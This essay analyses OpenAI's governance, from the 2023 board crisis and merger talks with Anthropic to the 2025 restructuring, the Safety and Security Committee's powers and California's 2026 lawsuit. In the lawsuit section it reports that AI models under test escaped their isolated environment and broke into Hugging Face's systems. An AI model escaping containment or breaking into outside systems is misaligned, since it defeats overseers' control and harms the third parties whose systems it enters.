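That same weekend the directors discussed handing OpenAI to Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI employees and led by Dario Amodei. Sutskever testified in his deposition that Toner told the board about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know which company had approached the other first. The directors then held a call with Amodei, his sister Daniela and at least one other person from Anthropic. Anthropic's representatives were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended very quickly.

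Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposed merger, but he recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. He confirmed the merger talks at the trial in May 2026, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). The New Guard, a newsletter covering the case, reports that on the same day Toner publicly disputed his recollection of who had favored the merger.

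The stop-and-assist clause does not seem to apply to the proposed merger under Anthropic's leadership, though the merger looks rather like what OpenAI had promised in it. The clause applies when another project is close to AGI. Sutskever described a proposal that arose because OpenAI had lost its chief executive, and he did not suggest that Anthropic was about to build AGI. He did not mention the clause when he described the talks, and the reports of his testimony do not connect the two. The directors could still have thought a merger good for the mission, but they would have needed an argument other than the clause.

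### Legal power and practical power

No investor could veto Altman's dismissal, and neither Microsoft nor the staff could vote the directors out. Altman had publicly endorsed this arrangement, telling Bloomberg in June 2023, "The board can fire me, I think that's important." *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* (Guest and Meaker, 2023) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord as saying, "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad."

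The directors fired Sam Altman, but they could not run OpenAI afterwards. Employees with a stake in the company had agreed that the mission took precedence over their interests, but that did not oblige them to keep working for a board they distrusted. An AI laboratory is worth very little without its researchers, and 97 percent of the staff had threatened to leave.

According to Toner, employees revolted partly because they heard that the only choices were Altman's immediate return with a new board of his choosing or the destruction of the company. She said that some stood to make a lot of money from the tender offer, some cared about their work and their colleagues, and some were afraid to oppose Altman in case he came back. The number of signatures doesn't show how many people signed for each reason. Nobody found out how many would have left, either, since the letter said only that they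 "may choose to resign".

Microsoft made the employees' threat to leave believable by promising jobs to all of them. While Microsoft discussed hiring most of the staff, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, estimated that paying them for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's shares. Other investors were working for Altman's return, and Microsoft signaled that it would not object, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Microsoft also supplied the computing power OpenAI depended on. A board that defied Microsoft would have needed another supplier and new funding while losing its workforce.

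Microsoft had some influence over who would replace the directors. Nadella acknowledged at the trial that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible board members and vetoed at least two, though he described their input as suggestions. Zilis recalled Nadella saying during the crisis that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", which she took to mean complete control. That overstates Microsoft's control, because the old directors still had to agree to any new board. But they were negotiating with a company that could hire OpenAI's staff and keep using its technology.

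### Defeat or a second judgment

One reading of Altman's return is that money and staff pressure overrode the duty. The directors had decided that OpenAI needed a different leader, and nothing they learned over the weekend gave them more reason to trust Altman. Sutskever's testimony at the trial fits this reading. He still defended the reasons for the dismissal, though he criticized his colleagues for rushing it and accepting poor legal advice. He said he had changed sides because he thought the company would otherwise be destroyed. Observer reports that he called his reversal a "Hail Mary".

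His explanation also supports a more charitable reading, that the board acted under the same duty when it fired Altman and when it reinstated him. Directors who owe a duty to a mission must choose the best option still open to them. By Monday, keeping Altman out probably meant losing most of the staff to Microsoft, so a conscientious director could reinstate him without abandoning the mission.

The second reading more plausibly explains the directors' thinking, but it offers little reassurance to anyone who expected the board to restrain a chief executive. Employees and Microsoft had made Altman's removal so damaging that even directors loyal to the mission had reason to give in. The duty could help the directors choose between Altman's return and the company's collapse, but it gave them no way to keep the company together without him.

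They did get concessions in return. Toner pointed out that Altman had not come back with a new board of his choosing. D'Angelo stayed, and Altman did not immediately regain his own seat. In March 2024, after the WilmerHale review, the new board gave Altman back his seat and elected three more directors. It also set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline and a committee on the mission, and tightened its conflict-of-interest policy. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified that she had worried about the new directors because they lacked "the same kind of safety experience".

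## What the 2025 restructuring kept of the duty, and how it has been tested

In December 2024, the directors who took over after Sam Altman's return in 2023 proposed a structure without the rule that OpenAI's mission comes before profit. After long negotiations with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, they kept the rule for safety and security and accepted a looser rule for everything else.

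### Ranking the mission and weighing it

The 2019 operating agreement ranked the mission above profit. Delaware law instead requires the directors of a PBC to balance three interests: the company's stated public benefit, the interests of people it materially affects, and shareholders' returns. Suppose a decision would set the mission back slightly and earn shareholders $5 billion. Directors who must put the mission first would have to reject it, however much shareholders stood to gain. Directors who must balance the three interests could approve or reject it, because the law does not set how much weight each interest gets.

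The two rules also differ in who can enforce them. Not For Private Gain (2025) pointed out in its May letter that only significant shareholders can sue a PBC for neglecting its public benefit. No one had done so in any reported case in the decade or more since Delaware passed the law.

### The plans and the arguments over them

Under OpenAI's December 2024 plan, a PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder with its own staff, working on charitable projects in health care, education and science. On 5 May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the PBC. OpenAI still intended to remove the caps on investors' returns, which it said no longer made sense "in a world of many great AGI companies".

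Ten days later, OpenAI defended the revised plan in its letter to Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion that year and Google $75 billion. Many potential investors had stayed out of OpenAI's recent funding rounds because the capped-profit company did not offer ordinary shares, and those who did invest had done so on the condition that it change its structure. OpenAI argued that if it fell behind, companies with no charitable mission could end up with AGI. The nonprofit would also get stock it could use much sooner than its claim on profits above the caps.

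OpenAI's account of its investors is plausible, although OpenAI created part of the urgency by accepting their conditions. The argument supports simpler shares, but it is a much weaker explanation for changing the directors' duties, because a PBC can issue ordinary stock and still put the mission first in its certificate of incorporation. Not For Private Gain asked the attorneys general to require that.

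The coalition also argued that the nonprofit's power to choose directors would not be enough, because any director it chose would still have to balance the three interests. The nonprofit could fire a director who favored profit, but the replacement would have the same duty and might have to make the same choice. The attorneys general would also lose influence, because they supervise charities and have no direct authority over how a PBC's board weighs profit against purpose.

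### The terms of October 2025

Both attorneys general agreed not to object to the restructuring after OpenAI accepted conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, dated 27 October, contains Bonta's conditions. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced her conditions the next day in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

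Under the memorandum, the nonprofit's directors owe fiduciary duties to the nonprofit, the mission and the nonprofit's "public beneficiaries". The Delaware announcement identifies those beneficiaries as "all of humanity", with the attorney general as their representative. Together, these duties come very close to the Charter's "primary fiduciary duty to humanity", but they apply only to the nonprofit's directors.

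The PBC's directors have a narrower duty. On safety and security issues, the memorandum requires them to consider only the mission, not the financial interests of shareholders or anyone else. On other matters, they balance the mission against other interests. The safety rule is stricter on paper than the 2019 rule, which put profit second but let directors consider it. It is in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, and the PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to amend that part.

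The SSC remains a committee of the nonprofit. It can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model falls within OpenAI's risk thresholds. A contract with the PBC was to give it an "effective approval right" over safety and security. Its chair cannot sit on the PBC's board but can attend all of that board's meetings.

The nonprofit also holds a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors and the right to remove them. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) explains that other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. According to OpenAI, when the restructuring closed, the nonprofit owned 26 percent of the company, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 percent. If every share carries one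 vote, removing a director against the nonprofit's wishes would take about nine-tenths of the other shares, including Microsoft's, and the nonprofit would then choose the replacement. The other shareholders' power over the board is therefore weak for now, but it will grow if OpenAI issues new shares and the nonprofit's percentage falls.

| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
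|---|---|---|---|
| Mission and profit | Mission took precedence | Balancing at best | Mission only on safety and security; balancing elsewhere |
| Nonprofit's control | Full management | A minority shareholder's votes | Appoints the PBC's directors; approval right on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | Reportedly about 2 percent, plus all profit above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion in stock | 26 percent, then worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
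| AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit to govern | No special right | No special right |

The nonprofit is richer in the short term. Whether it made a good exchange depends on how likely the profits above the caps were, and on the warrant, a right to more shares if the PBC's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI has not published enough about either to tell. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to favor speed when caution would be better for the public. The nonprofit would have some of that incentive even without the warrant, because it holds $130 billion in one company's stock.

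### What became of the Charter

California and Delaware worded their commitments on the Charter slightly differently. California's memorandum commits the PBC to "publish" the Charter, which it describes as the principles the PBC will use to carry out the mission. Delaware's announcement lists the PBC's use of those principles among OpenAI's commitments. Under a literal reading, OpenAI could meet California's requirement by keeping the Charter on its website, while Delaware's wording requires it to act on the principles. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got".

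Not For Private Gain accepts that OpenAI has recommitted itself to the Charter, including the stop-and-assist clause. But the PBC's certificate of incorporation does not contain that clause, and the coalition thinks the promise cannot legally bind the company unless it does. OpenAI must notify California's attorney general before the nonprofit consents to a change in the PBC's mission, but the memorandum does not require advance notice of a change to the Charter.

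The PBC now has to publish the sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", which only partly describes its own duties. The sentence is still a fair summary of what the nonprofit's directors owe. If "our" means the company that builds and sells ChatGPT, it is roughly right about safety and security but wrong about everything else, where the public benefit is one of three interests. The Charter was still online in September 2026, according to a compliance review by Not For Private Gain (2026). But in April of that year OpenAI had published a newer statement, "Our Principles", so new employees can now read a list of the company's principles that doesn't mention the duty. The newer statement does not release OpenAI from its agreements with the two states.

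### Two decisions under the old and new rules

Suppose the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) wants to hold back a model for six months because it might help people carry out cyberattacks, and the delay would cost $4 billion in revenue. Under the 2019 rules, the nonprofit's board could have ordered the delay, and investors had agreed in advance to accept the loss. Now the directors of the public benefit corporation must disregard the shareholders' loss, and if they still want to release the model, the SSC can stop them. In this case, the new rules protect the public about as well as the old ones did.

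A director who wanted to release the model could still argue that losing $4 billion would harm the mission itself, since OpenAI told California that it could not achieve its mission without raising far more money. The memorandum does not rule out this argument, although it does rule out shareholders' interests as a reason.

The outcome is also less certain if the danger is something other than an attack or an accident, such as a model that would put many people out of work. OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as "safety and security", nor has it published the September 2024 board resolution that defines the SSC's authority.

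Suppose legislators propose a law requiring independent audits of AI models. It would cut OpenAI's profits by $500 million a year, and the directors think it would do the public some good. Under mission precedence, the directors could not have lobbied against the law just to save the money. They would have had to argue that it was bad for the mission, perhaps because OpenAI would have less to spend on research. An attorney general could then have questioned the nonprofit's board about that argument, since the board had full control of the company.

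Since October 2025, whether the directors may oppose a law for the shareholders' sake has depended on whether lobbying is a safety and security issue. There is a decent case that lobbying on an audit law qualifies, because the rule covers safety and security issues "related to the OpenAI enterprise", but hardly any case that lobbying on a data center tax does. Not For Private Gain expressed regret that the attorneys general had not explicitly included lobbying. If the balancing rule applies, the directors may oppose the law for the shareholders' sake, provided they have weighed the public benefit. The nonprofit could replace them, but it could not order their successors to put the mission first.

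### The SSC and the overlapping boards

The best evidence that the SSC uses its power comes from its chair, Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026 that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also caused delays by asking for more data, and that nobody had pushed back. OpenAI has not disclosed when or why the committee made the two requests. The SSC existed before the restructuring, so the requests may predate it. The lack of pushback could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee has never asked it to give up much.

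The SSC's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help them oversee the PBC. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", although its SSC can overrule the PBC on safety.

The nonprofit and company boards share most of their members, which OpenAI defends as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". A director may therefore have to consider only the mission in one meeting and balance it against shareholders' returns in the next. The attorneys general required annual training on these duties. They also required that, within a year, a second director join Kolter in serving only on the nonprofit's board. On 9 September 2026 OpenAI gave that seat to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher.

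The *OpenAI Report Card*, which advocates published that October, called this the bare minimum because nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sat on both boards. If the nonprofit considered replacing the PBC's board, those nine would be voting on their own seats. Christiano's appointment better answers the complaint that the board lacked safety experience. The report card also criticized directors' business interests, citing a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman and Adam D'Angelo held shares. Their holdings do not prove that the contract was bad for OpenAI, especially if directors without a stake approved it.

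OpenAI must also publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, so the first was due around the end of October 2026. It had not published one by the time of Not For Private Gain's September review. The coalition wanted the report to describe how the SSC had used its authority and how OpenAI would carry out the stop-and-assist clause.

### California's lawsuit

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Partly because of this incident, Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that directors consider only the mission when making decisions about safety. The incident is strong evidence of poor safeguards but weak evidence that directors broke this rule, because the rule concerns the reasons for their decisions.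 Directors who considered only the mission could still have allowed poor safeguards if they were badly informed. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the SSC knew about earlier escapes.

Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions his office had secured would ensure "safety will be prioritized". On 16 November 2026 he sued both the nonprofit and the PBC. According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), he wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the practices he considers dangerous.

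The first page of California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to ordinary businesses, but no charity law. In the opening allegations, Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of testing without proper oversight models it knew to be dangerous. He writes that AI developers must act safely and lawfully "like any business". He does not accuse the nonprofit's directors of neglecting their charitable purpose in those allegations.

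Bonta has more power than almost anyone to enforce the duty to humanity, but he based his case mainly on laws that would also apply to a laboratory with no Charter or nonprofit. He probably did this because a charity law claim would require him to challenge directors' judgment, to which courts usually defer, whereas a nuisance claim concerns the danger to the public. The case could still involve charitable duties, because California's unfair competition law lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other laws.

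In the 2025 memorandum, OpenAI promised to give Bonta's office "timely information about its operations" for regular meetings. Bonta alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. If he can prove this, it might help him argue that OpenAI also broke the memorandum.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Problems at other laboratories are a reasonable argument for industry-wide rules, but they do not rebut the charge that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions.

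### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

Three days after Bonta sued, the AI Now Institute, a research group, published *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a comparison of leading AI companies by the law professor Maroussia Lévesque. Lévesque (2026) argues that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all "move to the beat of the market" when money and mission conflict, although each claims to work for humanity's benefit. Google's parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary for-profit corporation, and Anthropic is a PBC with a separate trust meant to protect its mission.

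Anthropic's trust can appoint a majority of the company's board, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters*. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026). OpenAI's nonprofit can appoint every director of the PBC, but it received about a quarter of the PBC's stock, and most of its directors also sit on the PBC's board. OpenAI's nonprofit therefore has more formal power than Anthropic's trust but is less independent.

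If companies with such different structures behave alike, their need for capital probably matters more than their legal form. But three companies are a small sample, and they compete for the same staff and customers, so each limits what the others can do. Comparing them also does not show what each would have done under another structure. Kolter's two requests for delay may be cases where OpenAI's structure made a difference.

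OpenAI reportedly plans to list on the stock market in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain wants it to confirm that the Class N rights and the SSC's contract will survive the listing. Lévesque (2026), in *Coming Soon*, a summary of the report, expects listings to weaken companies' incentives to put mission above profit, but also to give activists new ways to hold companies to their commitments. Listed companies have to disclose risks, and investors can sue over misleading statements. Someone who buys OpenAI's stock may therefore have a better chance of challenging its safety claims in court than a member of the public relying on the Charter.
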